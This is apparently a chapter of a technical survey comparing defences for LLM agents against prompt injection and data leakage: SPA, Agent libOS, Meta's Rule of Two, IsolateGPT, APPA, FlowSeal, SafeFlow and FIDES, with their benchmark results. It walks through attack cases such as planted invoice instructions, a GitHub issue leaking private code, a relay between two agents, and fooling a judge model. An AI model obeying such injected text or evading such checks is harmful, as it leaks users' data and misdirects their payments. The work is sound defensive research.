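The checker compares ℓ<sub>step</sub> with the tool's limits on secrecy and trust. In the calendar example, the condition is untrusted, so every call in either branch is untrusted too. If creating an event requires trusted inputs, the checker rejects the plan.

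The same rule stops a plan from emailing "rich!" to an outsider when a customer's balance is high, because the condition depends on confidential data. It also blocks a loop that fetches a public page once for each item in a secret list.

These restrictions end when the branch or loop ends. In the earlier example, opening a recipe page blocked the rent payment. SPA could therefore allow that payment, because the payment step wouldn't use the page or depend on a condition taken from it.

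Garby and colleagues got around CaMeL's tracking with a flag that a program changed inside a branch and read afterwards. SPA's language doesn't allow this, because each variable can be assigned only once and a variable created in a branch disappears when the branch ends. A plan could keep the flag in a file instead, but the protection would then depend on the policies for the tools that write and read the file. Errors can also leak information about a secret value. If the value makes a step fail, an outsider may notice that a later public step never happened.

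### Using a result in a later request

Fixing one plan doesn't protect the next one if the planner can read stored results. In an example from *SPA*, a user asks on Monday for the details of an invoice from Acme. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account and a planted instruction. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday".

SPA stores the invoice's contents, labels and description separately, and only the description reaches Tuesday's planner. The planner wrote most of that description on Monday, before any tool had opened the invoice, so the attacker could not put an instruction in it. If Tuesday's plan retrieves the invoice, the contents come back with their original labels. The checker then rejects a payment to the untrusted account, but it would also reject a payment based on a genuine invoice from the same untrusted source.

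### What the tests of SPA found

The tests ran four versions of SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. Each version did 97 runs without an attack and 949 with one. The injections used knowledge of the tools each task required. Two versions planned with the descriptions of the real tools. The other two planned without those descriptions, which a hostile server could use to influence the plan. They invented suitable tools from the request alone, and the software then tried to match them to real ones.

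| Tools in the plan | Label checks | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Off | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| Real | On | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Invented | Off | 14.1% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Invented | On | 6.7% | 8.9% | 0% |

With real tools, fixing the plan alone stopped all but four attacks. All four occurred in one banking task, where the quarantined model read hostile text and its output reached sensitive tools. Three led to unauthorized transfers and one to a changed password. The label checks stopped all four but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half.

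That trade may be better than it looks from four attacks in 949, because the benchmark's injections mostly try to add actions, which a fixed plan already prevents. An attacker who knew about SPA would target the values instead, as in the banking task, and only the label checks protect those.

The checks rejected about 53% of runs, although Costa and colleagues classify only about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as data-dependent. Most rejections therefore had another cause, typically an untrusted result passed to a tool that required trusted inputs. SPA sets one trust requirement for all of a tool's arguments. If its email tool requires trusted inputs, the agent can't send a colleague a summary of a web page, even when the user chose the recipient. Separate requirements for each argument, which Kolluri and colleagues allow, would probably let the agent complete some of these tasks.

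The versions with invented tools are barely usable, because about three quarters of their runs failed when the software couldn't match an invented tool to a real one. Even their low scores overstate how well they work, because five banking tasks counted as complete although no plan had run. The accounts in those tasks already met the benchmark's conditions. The tests also didn't include an ordinary agent with the same model, so they don't show how much planning in advance lowers performance by itself.

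To test stored results, the researchers split each task into two to five requests. With real tools and label checks, SPA completed 35.3% of tasks, and 0.2% of attacks (two runs) were counted as successful. SPA had rejected the plan in both runs, so the benchmark probably miscounted them. When an earlier request had stored a needed result, later plans retrieved it 89.9% of the time, even though its contents were hidden from the planner.

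Another version, without label checks, showed stored contents to later planners. Attacks succeeded in 0.6% of runs, compared with 0.3% when the contents were hidden. This is weak evidence that showing them is safe, because AgentDojo's injections were not designed to take effect during a later request.

### Checking authority without a trusted plan

Agent libOS takes nearly the opposite approach. The model reads everything and chooses its steps as it goes, and the software checks each operation when it is about to touch a file, a repository or an outside service. An operation can go ahead only if it meets all of these conditions:

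- The agent has a capability for this operation on this resource.
- The operation is within any limits set for the task.
- A fixed policy or a person allows it.
- The agent has enough of its budget left, for example of model calls or data transfer.

If the operation sends data out, the destination must also be cleared to receive it, or a person must approve a single release of exactly that data. Zhang designed this for agents that acquire new tools or write their own. An agent does not gain authority to use a tool by seeing it, and it can give any helper it starts no more authority than it has.

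Git, the program that manages versions of code, shows why checks need to be close to the operation. Its commands accept options that can run other programs or change where data goes, so a filter for suspicious commands could easily miss a dangerous one. In Agent libOS, the model chooses from a list of defined Git operations rather than writing commands freely, and it can push only to destinations already in the repository's settings. A push needs a capability for both the repository and the destination. The software separately checks the labels on the code, so permission to push doesn't cover code that contains a secret.

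Zhang states that hostile text can still change what the model decides to do, including by making it misuse its legitimate authority. For example, if an agent may post on a public issue tracker, a planted instruction could make it post something false that reveals no secrets. An operation can require trusted data, which would prevent this but bring back label creep, because Agent libOS keeps labels even when the model seems not to have used the labeled text.

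The main safety test had 33 tasks with scripted actions and no language model.

| Version | Tasks with no safety failure | Unauthorized effects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Direct access to tools | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Confirmation before tool calls | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |
| Restrictions by type of tool | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |

Agent libOS also blocked none of the 119 actions it should have allowed, whereas restricting tools by type blocked 15 of 24. Zhang deliberately kept the three alternatives simple, so the table doesn't show how Agent libOS compares with good competing products. Removing Agent libOS's approval check caused no safety failures, which suggests that these tasks did little to test the check.

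With a real model, Agent libOS completed all 12 runs safely and correctly, three in each of four workflows. In one workflow, the agent had to issue a partial refund through a customer website while ignoring an injected instruction. The runs show that the system can do useful work, but 12 are too few to establish how reliable it is, since a system that failed one run in five would still pass all 12 about 7% of the time. Zhang reports no results on AgentDojo, so these results can't be compared directly with SPA's.

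### When an email contains the next steps

Kolluri and colleagues describe a task that is hard to plan in advance. The user asks the agent to complete a ten-item to-do list in an email from an untrusted source, and each item needs a consequential action.

The planner built by Wu and colleagues would see the items only if the user had marked the sender as trusted. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return. The code can pass values along, but the planner can't read the list and then write ten new steps.

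SPA could get a little further. Its plan might have the quarantined model sort the items into types, then loop over them with a branch for each type, such as scheduling a meeting or sending a reply. The planner would have to anticipate every type of item. Even then, the whole loop would have the email's untrusted label, and the checker would reject any action that required trusted inputs. Without the label checks, the plan would run, but a hostile email could determine which branches ran and the details of each action.

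Agent libOS could let the model read the list and carry out each item it had authority for, provided those operations didn't require trusted data. It couldn't distinguish a genuine item from one an attacker had added if both were within that authority.

A person can tell the user's genuine list from an attacker's. Kolluri and colleagues point out that if the person approves the email once, before the agent reads it, the agent can carry out all ten items without ten separate approvals. SPA cannot accept such an approval, so it rejects both lists.

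## Keeping services apart in separate sessions or agents

Labels, variables and fixed plans let one agent work with several services while software controls what passes between them. A cruder method is to choose which services the agent can reach before the task starts. Data can then mix freely within a session, so nobody has to work out where a particular sentence came from. A session lasts until someone restarts the agent with a fresh context.

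The case for separating services rests on a pessimistic assumption about models. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assumes that an attacker who gets text into the context controls everything the model does next, including its tool calls. The damage then depends on which tools the agent has and what they can reach.

### Narrowing a session

The simplest limit is to connect fewer services. With *n* services, text from each can influence calls to the *n* − 1 others, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible routes, or 2 for two services, 20 for five and 90 for ten. When Maloyan and Namiot put one server under an attacker's control, attacks spread to other servers 34.2% of the time with two servers and 72.4% of the time with five. Some applications make it easy to switch services off. ChatMCP has a switch for each server and each tool, according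 to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), though MCP leaves such boundaries to the application. Switching a service off also stops the agent from doing tasks that need it, such as checking an order database to tell a customer where a parcel is.

An agent with read-only access can't carry out an injected instruction to delete or overwrite something. It also can't make harmless changes, such as moving a dentist's appointment, and it can still leak data, as the Notion attack showed.

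Invariant Labs, the security company that found the attack through GitHub's MCP server, published a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Before each repository call, the software compares the repository's name and owner with those in earlier calls and blocks the call if either differs. Under this rule, the agent in that attack would still have read the malicious issue in the public repository, but it could not have opened the private one. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the company also recommended access tokens that cover only what the task needs. A narrow token is more reliable than the session rule because GitHub enforces it regardless of what the agent's software does. The session rule covers only the calls on its list, and a search across all of a user's code might not include a repository name to compare.

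With either measure, the agent can't make a change to both a shared library and the app that uses it if they are in separate repositories. Similarly, limiting an agent to one mailbox keeps an employee's private mail out of work messages, but it also prevents the agent from forwarding a travel receipt from the private account to the work one. The limit wouldn't have helped Alex, whose agent found Priya's sales figures and Marco's question in the same inbox.

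Limiting where an agent can send data is meant to keep secrets from leaking even if an attacker controls the agent while it holds them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives two examples: sending email only to trusted recipients, and opening only web addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones the agent composed. The email limit prevents the agent from answering a new customer, and the web limit prevents it from using a timetable site that expects the date and station in the address.

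### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta combined these limits into one rule for developers. The name comes from Chromium's *Security* guidance for programmers, which says that code should never combine more than two of three hazards: an unsafe language, untrustworthy input and running without a sandbox. Meta's version says that until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

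- **A:** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent takes in hostile text, then opens something private, and then sends it out. Preventing any one of these steps stops the theft, as Meta shows with an agent that manages email.

| Properties kept | Limit on the email agent | Another of Meta's examples | A task this rules out |
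|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads mail only from trusted senders | A coding agent that filters its sources by author | Answering a stranger's enquiry |
| A and C | Has no real mail, only test data | A research browser without the user's logins | Checking the user's own orders |
| A and B | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | A travel assistant that asks before booking | Buying a cheap ticket while the user sleeps |

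If a task needs all three, the agent has to start a new session partway through or work under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions. Meta admits that this works poorly for agents that run in the background, where approval is disruptive or ineffective.

The lethal trifecta covers only data theft, while property C also includes changes such as payments. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available at the time. His main reason was an October 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, using attacks that adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although success rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority.

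The Rule of Two resembles the label policy that stops an agent from posting publicly once its context is both untrusted and private, but it depends on what the agent could read, not just what it has read so far. An agent that can open strangers' email counts as exposed to untrusted content even if no such email arrives. The rule therefore blocks more tasks, but an administrator can check it against a list of connections before anything runs. The list needs rechecking when a connector gains new tools, as Dropbox's did.

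Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the open web and then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. An injection from the web might still be in the context, but the agent could no longer send anything out. The switch has to last for the rest of the session because the context now holds private data. The agent must also be unable to change the internal systems, or it would have all three properties.

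An agent that reads untrusted content and can act externally can still do harm without access to secrets. For example, if it reads strangers' posts and publishes under a company's name, an injection could make it publish something false. Developers can avoid this by treating the company's account as a sensitive system.

An agent with both B and C can leak private data by accident. The coding agents that put 13,000 internal screenshots into public repositories had private material and a way to publish it, and no attacker was involved. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

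### IsolateGPT

An assistant can keep services apart without the user opening a new session for each one. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that ran each app in its own process, with its own model and memory. A central hub passed requests between the apps, for example when the user wanted to email a report stored in a cloud drive. The system used GPT-4 and is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows in detail what isolation involves.

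1. The hub chooses the email app and starts it with the data it needs.
2. The email app's model decides that it needs a file. It can't contact the drive app, so ordinary software attached to the email app asks the hub for help.
3. The hub supplies the format for a request and for the reply.
4. The email app submits its request in that format. The hub forwards it to the drive app.
5. The drive app finds the file, and its reply returns through the hub.

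The user has to consent to the call for help, the request and the reply, unless an earlier permission covers them. The user then has to approve sending the email too. Before the task starts, the hub predicts which apps will be needed. If a request doesn't fit that prediction, the hub adds a warning to the permission dialog.

In one test, a malicious ride-hailing app told the model to add $10 to a competitor's fares. The attack worked when both apps shared a context and failed when each had its own. In another test, with no attacker, a user gave a medical app details of heart surgery and later asked a travel app to book a flight. Without isolation, the model put the surgery in the booking's "other information". IsolateGPT, which isolates the apps, asked the user before sharing data between them. The user refused, but then had to type in a name and email address again.

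Wu, Roesner and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded, while with isolation, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, which always included a warning. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because an attack that reached the dialog still needed the user's approval. The test had no real users, so it doesn't show how many people would have approved.

IsolateGPT keeps an attack on the email app from spreading to the drive, but it doesn't protect an app from the content it handles. A hostile email can still take over the email app, which can read the whole mailbox and, if the user approves, send from it.

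Both versions did equally well on the functional tests, but the isolated version was slower. Requests that needed apps to work together took it 49 seconds on average, compared with 25 for the other version, even though the test software granted every permission immediately. On a sample of the requests, the isolated version cost 1.85 times as much to run.

### Three isolation settings for MCP

Maloyan and Namiot measured the same trade-off for MCP servers in January 2026. Having found that the specification defines no isolation between servers, they compared three settings:

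| Data flow between servers | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted (MCP's default) | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user roughly halved the attacks and lowered task completion by about 7 percentage points. Forbidding the flow prevented most of the remaining attacks, but the agent failed about a third of the tasks it could finish when unrestricted.

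For the middle row, Maloyan and Namiot assumed that users review each prompt carefully, but they concede that in practice many may click "Allow" out of habit. Telling the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation was a weak substitute, since 47.2% of cross-server attacks still succeeded.

The exact rates deserve some caution, partly because the models date from 2024 and partly because the size of the gap between MCP and direct tool calls is hard to explain. Cross-server attacks succeeded only 19.7% of the time when the agent called equivalent tools without MCP. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the difference to the protocol, but tools called directly normally share one context too.

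The researchers propose an extension to the protocol called AttestMCP. Each server would need a signed certificate stating what it may do, each message would carry a code proving which server sent it, and data could cross between servers only with the user's permission. The extension would also mark text that a server submits through sampling, a feature that lets servers ask the host's model to write something. A hostile server could present such text as the user's own, and none of the three applications they examined showed the difference. These attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time. Since the July 2026 revision, servers make sampling requests only within a reply to the client, according to the Model Context Protocol specification.

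With AttestMCP, the overall attack rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%, and the extension added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each message. Maloyan and Namiot report a rate of 8.7% for cross-server attacks. This is the same as the rate for forbidding the flow in the comparison, but AttestMCP asks the user by default, and that setting had a rate of 31.7%. If the 8.7% comes from the strict setting, the completion rate to quote with it is 61.8%, not 87.4%.

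A certificate identifies a server but doesn't show that the data the server returns is safe. GitHub's server could have a valid certificate and still return an issue written by an attacker. Certificates would also help little if most servers lacked them, because users would probably choose the setting that accepts servers without one.

### Dividing the work among agents

A company could also give each group of services to a different agent, so that a secret in one agent's context doesn't restrict the others. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this at the University of Wisconsin-Madison to find which arrangements spread labels least.

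The simulation ran no language model. It generated more than 9,000 random tasks, each with 4 to 20 tool calls, in which some calls needed the results of others. It then divided the calls among the agents. Some calls introduced a sensitive label. An agent that received sensitive data, or merely passed it on, kept the label for the rest of the task, and nothing could remove it. For each task, the researchers calculated

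utility loss = sensitive tool calls ÷ all tool calls,

where a call counts as sensitive if it introduces the sensitive label or runs under it. This is a proxy for lost usefulness, because a real policy would still allow many of those calls. A loss of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of tasks fail.

The best layout was a mesh, in which every agent can contact every other directly. In a star, where all messages go through a central agent, that agent soon picks up the sensitive label and passes it on. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the mesh matched the ideal layout, while the star's loss was about 5 percentage points higher. The extra loss may not apply to a hub like IsolateGPT's, where ordinary software relays the messages without putting them into a model's context.

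Using more agents reduced the loss in every layout, because each context holds less. But someone has to monitor the links between agents, and a mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for 20. The researchers suggest sparser random networks as a compromise, and calculate that one type would need 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. That average includes networks too sparse to connect all the agents. The five-agent network of this type in the test had 7 of the 10 possible links, only 30% fewer than a mesh.

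Grouping the sensitive tools also helped in every layout. For example, a company might give all its banking tools to one agent, so that its travel and calendar agents rarely touch financial data. Some loss remained even with the best layout and grouping, because tasks often need a result from a sensitive tool. Gregory and colleagues conclude that layout can't replace a way to remove labels safely.

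### Messages between separated agents

Separation fails if the agents can send each other ordinary text. Suppose a company responds to the GitHub attack by using two agents that each satisfy the Rule of Two. One reads public issues and posts replies, so it has properties A and C. The other works on private code and can't publish anything, so it has only B.

1. The public agent reads an issue with a hidden instruction to obtain the company's private code.
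2. It asks the private agent for that code, explaining that it needs the code to resolve the issue.
3. The private agent treats this as a colleague's request and sends the code.
4. The public agent posts the code in its reply.

Together, the two agents have {A, C} ∪ {B} = {A, B, C}, so the rule has to apply to the pair. If the private agent could receive requests but never answer, as with Meta's one-way switch, the injection would reach the code and stop there, but the public agent would get no help with its replies.

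An attacker's text can also pass between sessions. An agent might save notes from a web page containing that text in one session, then open them in another that has access to private mail and can send messages. The second session starts with a fresh context, but opening the notes adds the attacker's text to it.

Wu, Roesner and colleagues anticipated the problem, so they let IsolateGPT's apps exchange messages only in fixed formats. Software can check a date or a whole number, but a person has to read free text. Even short text is hard to confirm as safe. Researchers whose work Willison describes suggest that a coding agent should see outside documentation only as a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wonders whether an attacker could still do harm with a function called `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, whose name contains a command for deleting files.

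Messages can also carry labels, as they do in the Wisconsin simulation. The private agent's answer would then be marked private, and a policy check would stop the public agent from posting it. But receiving the answer would also make the public agent's context private, so the check would block its replies to other issues for the rest of the session.

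## Rules for releasing restricted data

Nothing the public agent reads later can make its context public again. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *APPA* that if the software blocks a message because the recipient isn't on the reader list, further reading never clears the block. With 20 possible readers and two trust levels, the label can change at most 21 times, after which nobody is left on the list.

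In the simulation by Gregory and colleagues, layouts that didn't directly link every pair of agents fell further behind the ideal as tasks grew from 4 to 20 tool calls, even though each task had only one sensitive call. Agents therefore need exceptions to the restrictions, and any exception could leak data.

### What an exception has to specify

*Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, sorts release rules by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when it happens. A company might limit what it releases by publishing its average salary but no individual salaries. A seller might limit when information is released by waiting until the buyer has paid. Robust declassification limits who controls a release by keeping attackers from influencing it. A rule for an agent also has to name the recipients, since a colleague may be allowed to see figures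 that a customer may not.

A release rule can fail if it omits a detail such as who chooses the data to be released. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop record up to four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the digits, so an attacker can request different ones each time and get a full 16-digit number after four purchases.

The single-use releases in Agent libOS are much narrower. Zhang ties each one to the exact data, one agent, one destination, and the versions of the sources, the policy and the list of trusted recipients in force when it was approved. An approval to send a draft doesn't apply once the draft has been edited. A release also can't control what the recipient does with the data afterwards.

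Declassification relaxes the confidentiality half of a label, and endorsement relaxes the integrity half. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes both as controlled exceptions that cover only selected data.

- **Declassification:** An agent reads a confidential personnel file and emails the name of a new employee's onboarding buddy to someone who may not read the file. The name gains a reader, and the rest of the file stays confidential.
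- **Endorsement:** A supplier's invoice contains an account number. An employee checks the number against the contract and marks it as trusted, so the agent can use it in a payment. Nobody new may read the invoice.

In the programming language designed by Garby and colleagues, endorsing data (marking it as trusted) doesn't release it, so a secret password stays secret after it is endorsed. If untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement, the result stays untrusted, so an attacker can't gain anything by triggering an endorsement.

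### APPA and unlabelled tools

APPA is software that checks an agent's tool calls, for example at a gateway in front of MCP servers. Before running a call, it works out what label the context would have afterward and checks the call against that label. It also checks the result the tool returns, in case it differs from what the tool declared.

The early check matters for tools that read and send in one step. For example, a tool might fetch a confidential legal packet and email it to an outside lawyer. The agent's context contains no secrets when the agent calls the tool, so a check of the context's current label would allow the tool to send the packet.

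Many tools have no labels. APPA marks their results "unknown" and lets the agent continue until a check needs the missing label. A cast, which is a conversion that the company has registered in advance, then assigns one. Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may give. If the ceiling allows the readers *R*<sub>max</sub> and the trust level *t*<sub>max</sub>, APPA accepts a label (*R*, *t*) only if

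*R* ⊆ *R*<sub>max</sub> and *t* ≤ *t*<sub>max</sub>.

For example, a company could register a classifier for its internal wiki with "all employees" as the ceiling. If the classifier labels a page "public", APPA rejects the label and blocks the call, so a wrong label can't open the page to people outside the company. But if it labels a page about someone's salary "all employees" when only the personnel department should see it, the label passes. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that casts are as safe as complete labelling, but they assume that each cast is at least as strict as the correct label.

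### How APPA continues after a block

When APPA blocks a call, it searches the options that the company's policy allows and offers them to the agent. Suppose an agent wants to read a customer's support ticket, which only employees may see, and then file a public bug report. Reading the ticket in the ordinary way would rule out the report. Depending on the policy, the agent could:

- accept the restriction and give up the public report;
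- read the ticket in a temporary branch, a copy of the conversation that returns only an answer in a fixed format;
- have a registered program remove the private details;
- ask an authority, which can be a person, a fixed rule or a second model, to approve one exact call.

Some blocks have a simpler remedy, such as logging a legal clearance before sending contract terms.

An approval doesn't change any label, so the next message to the same person needs another approval. The branch relies on restricted output types, which can't guarantee that an answer is true. Whoever sets up APPA has to decide whether the agent may treat such an answer as trusted or show it to more people.

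Kravchenko and colleagues used AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, a set of 20 corporate tasks they wrote themselves. They avoided AgentDojo because current models resist its injections. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of them in 160 office runs without a defence, so even an ineffective defence would have scored perfectly. The Bench-Corp results cover three models, with and without a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow planted instructions.

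| Setup on Bench-Corp | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| APPA | 87–91% | 0% |
| APPA with an open policy | 88–93% | 30–38% |
| Two FIDES configurations | 36–46% | 26–35% |

On AgentThreatBench, APPA also allowed no successful attacks, but it completed 64% to 77% of tasks, compared with 83% to 98% for undefended agents. Completion depended heavily on the recovery options. GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 35% without a list of remedies, and to 56.5% without branches. No attack succeeded in either case, so the security came from the checks, not the recovery options.

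The comparison with FIDES is less informative because the team designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's features and wrote FIDES policies without rules for exact recipients or the order of steps. Zero attacks in 1,320 guarded runs is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because those runs repeated only 44 task designs. A small side test measured release directly, using 30 deliveries the agent should have made and 30 it should have withheld. APPA withheld all 30 forbidden deliveries and made 24 of the permitted ones. Both FIDES configurations withheld all 60.

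### FlowSeal's check on recipients

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) considers an outsider who persuades an assistant to disclose information without using prompt injection. In the paper's running example, Jane's agent knows Mark's psychiatric diagnosis, and his former wife Emily wants it. An earlier defence tells the model to get Mark's consent whenever somebody requests information about him. This defence fails if the model doesn't recognise that somebody is making such a request.

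FlowSeal moves that decision out of the conversation:

1. Someone registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it. Software can also do this from existing access lists.
2. Ordinary code intercepts every call that writes or shares something, and identifies the recipient.
3. If the recipient is trusted, the call goes ahead. If the recipient is on a blocked list, the call stops, whatever it contains.
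4. If the recipient is unknown, the code collects the protected records that this person may not receive. It gives them to a separate model, the content checker, along with the proposed message. The checker doesn't see the conversation and answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".
5. After a block, the agent can rewrite the message or ask the record's owner for consent.

The researchers tried three kinds of attack and measured the share of sensitive items that leaked.

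| Attack | Earlier consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the disclosure as shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Learns from what the agent leaves unchanged | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splits the request and the disclosure between channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal also completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the consent prompt. Much of this performance depends on the content checker. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed result of "BLOCKED", the agent completed no harmless tasks, because every recipient in the test was unknown. With a fixed result of "SAFE", leaks from the first attack rose to 24.9%. The code guarantees that a check takes place, but a model determines the outcome for unknown recipients. The paper's confidentiality theorem therefore excludes cases where the checker wrongly returns "SAFE".

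The checker's main weakness is that it can miss paraphrased data. It also can't protect a fact that nobody registered, which is why the agent disclosed a health detail in one run. In a live test with Gmail and Notion, leaks from the second attack fell from 34.7% with another defence to zero with FlowSeal. That test counted only word-for-word copies, so it would have missed paraphrased leaks.

FlowSeal also withholds data it should release. In a test where the owners were willing to consent, it disclosed 32.7% of the requested items, while four prompt-based defences disclosed 61% to 86%. FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often than the agents using those defences.

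Shim and colleagues say that an approval makes the recipient trusted for the approved records, but also that messages to trusted recipients always go through. A developer would have to distinguish recipients trusted for particular records from those trusted for everything. Otherwise, consent to share one record could release all of them.

### Who enforces the rules in FIDES

Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, partly because it would not fit into their benchmark. They argue that FIDES would be vulnerable to their attacks because "All policy enforcement of FIDES are performed by the LLM backend". Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as having "a policy engine that deterministically enforces security policies".

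The pseudocode in the FIDES paper confirms Costa and colleagues' account. The program that runs the agent loop tests each tool call and aborts if the test fails, without querying the model. Kravchenko and colleagues also describe FIDES as controlling tool calls deterministically.

The model still chooses which variables to open and what to write, but the check applies even if the model is confused. If Emily isn't on the reader list for Mark's diagnosis, the permitted-flow rule would stop the agent from writing the diagnosis on a page she can read, however she worded the request. This would work only if the company had labelled the diagnosis and applied the rule to page edits. To stop the second attack, the rule would have to cover deletions too, because Emily can work out which entries are true from the ones the agent doesn't delete.

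### SafeFlow and the limits of evidence

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful tasks split among several agents. One agent might read a file of credentials, a second might rewrite the contents, and a third might draft an email to an outsider. Each step can look harmless on its own.

1. SafeFlow labels the original request, using a model, keyword patterns and the known functions of the tools. The standard policy has seven labels, for example for sensitive data, credentials and sending data outside.
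2. A model divides the work among the agents. Fixed code copies the labels along every message and handover, and holds back irreversible actions such as sending the email.
3. For each step, a model fills in a form with a summary, the labels that apply, the passages that support them and anything that remains unclear.
4. Fixed rules examine the record of the whole job. They release a held action only if the task needs it, the target is authorised and the record shows no forbidden path, such as one from credentials to an outside address.
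5. SafeFlow records the reason for its decision, which this last step can't change.

In the example, the draft email still has the credentials label from the first agent's file, so the rules discard it.

Dai and colleagues state that the model's explanations "cannot independently authorize release". But the passages the model selects can serve as evidence that an action is necessary or authorised, which gives it more influence than the quotation suggests. Across 440 harmful jobs from four benchmarks, 12.7% of attacks succeeded with the defence, compared with 69.3% without one and 27.5% with the best of three alternatives. The agents still completed about 91% of harmless tasks, down from 95%. The rules can match only what is recorded, so they miss a forbidden path if the model fails to label the credentials or the log doesn't connect the reading of the file with the later email.

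A more detailed policy with 14 labels reduced successful attacks to 8.9% but raised false alarms from 5.9% to 7.4%. When agents passed on only three of the seven standard labels to one another, 22.8% of attacks succeeded.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Models that judge other models' output are easy to mislead. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports on an attack that uses optimised text to sway such a judge. Three methods for detecting the attack missed between 40% and 100% of cases. The judges in that research did not decide whether to release data, so these rates don't apply directly to a release checker. But a release checker has a similar weakness, because an attacker may have influenced the message it reads.

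The designs differ mainly in how much a wrong judgement can release.

| Design | What fixed code decides | What a model may decide | Result of a wrong "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | When a call needs an exception, and the limits of each authority | Labels for unlabelled data and single approvals, if the company allows it | A leak within the limits set in advance |
| FlowSeal | Which messages need a content check | Whether a message to an unknown recipient is safe | The message goes out |
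| SafeFlow | Whether the record permits an action | Which labels and passages enter the record | The rules may miss a forbidden path |
| Agent libOS | Whether the agent has the authority and the labels allow the call | Only whether to stop a call or refer it to a person | The fixed checks still apply |

SafeFlow is the only one of the three new designs whose evaluation directly attacked the defence's own model. When the researchers hid instructions for that model in retrieved text, the attack success rate rose only from 12.7% to at most 15.4%. Attacks that tried to hide the evidence succeeded 20.9% to 24.5% of the time, and the strongest of four known ways of disguising a harmful request reached 32.3%. Having the model fill in a form evidently protects it fairly well against direct orders, but less well against tasks that don't look harmful.

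Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so their results don't show how FlowSeal's checker would handle a message that contained instructions for it. The risk of a leak also grows with repeated attempts. FlowSeal leaked at least one item in 2.4% of runs under the second attack, so 30 independent conversations would give the attacker about an even chance of learning at least one item.

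APPA lets a company limit which recipients a second model can approve. If the model can approve messages only to the company's outside lawyers, an attacker who fools it still can't have the packet sent anywhere else. But if the model can approve any recipient, APPA has the same weakness as FlowSeal.

Zhang's rule for Agent libOS is the safest of these, because a model can add a restriction but never remove one. An attacker who fools the model is no better off than if the model weren't there. However, a person or a rule written in advance has to approve every exception, including harmless ones.

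## The cost in completed tasks and user approvals

When a rule blocks a call the user wanted, the agent must leave the task unfinished or get somebody to approve an exception. Researchers have mostly measured the unfinished tasks. Some agents that seem to do poorly by that measure seem to do much better when approvals are counted too.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested their planner, FIDES, with GPT-4o. FIDES hides untrusted data in variables, and they compared it with a basic agent that reads everything. They ran both agents with and without rules on labels.

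Without rules, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent. FIDES without rules let 21 through, because its planner could open a hidden text and then carry on as normal. With rules, no injection succeeded against either agent.

That zero comes from a manual review. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with rules. The researchers did not count an attack as successful if the policy had blocked the call, if the policy allowed the action (such as a message telling people only what they could already read), or if the injection changed only the text of an answer. So no attack got past the rules, but a user could still have received a false recommendation.

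The labelling also favoured the defence. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company does not know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Environment | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
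|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

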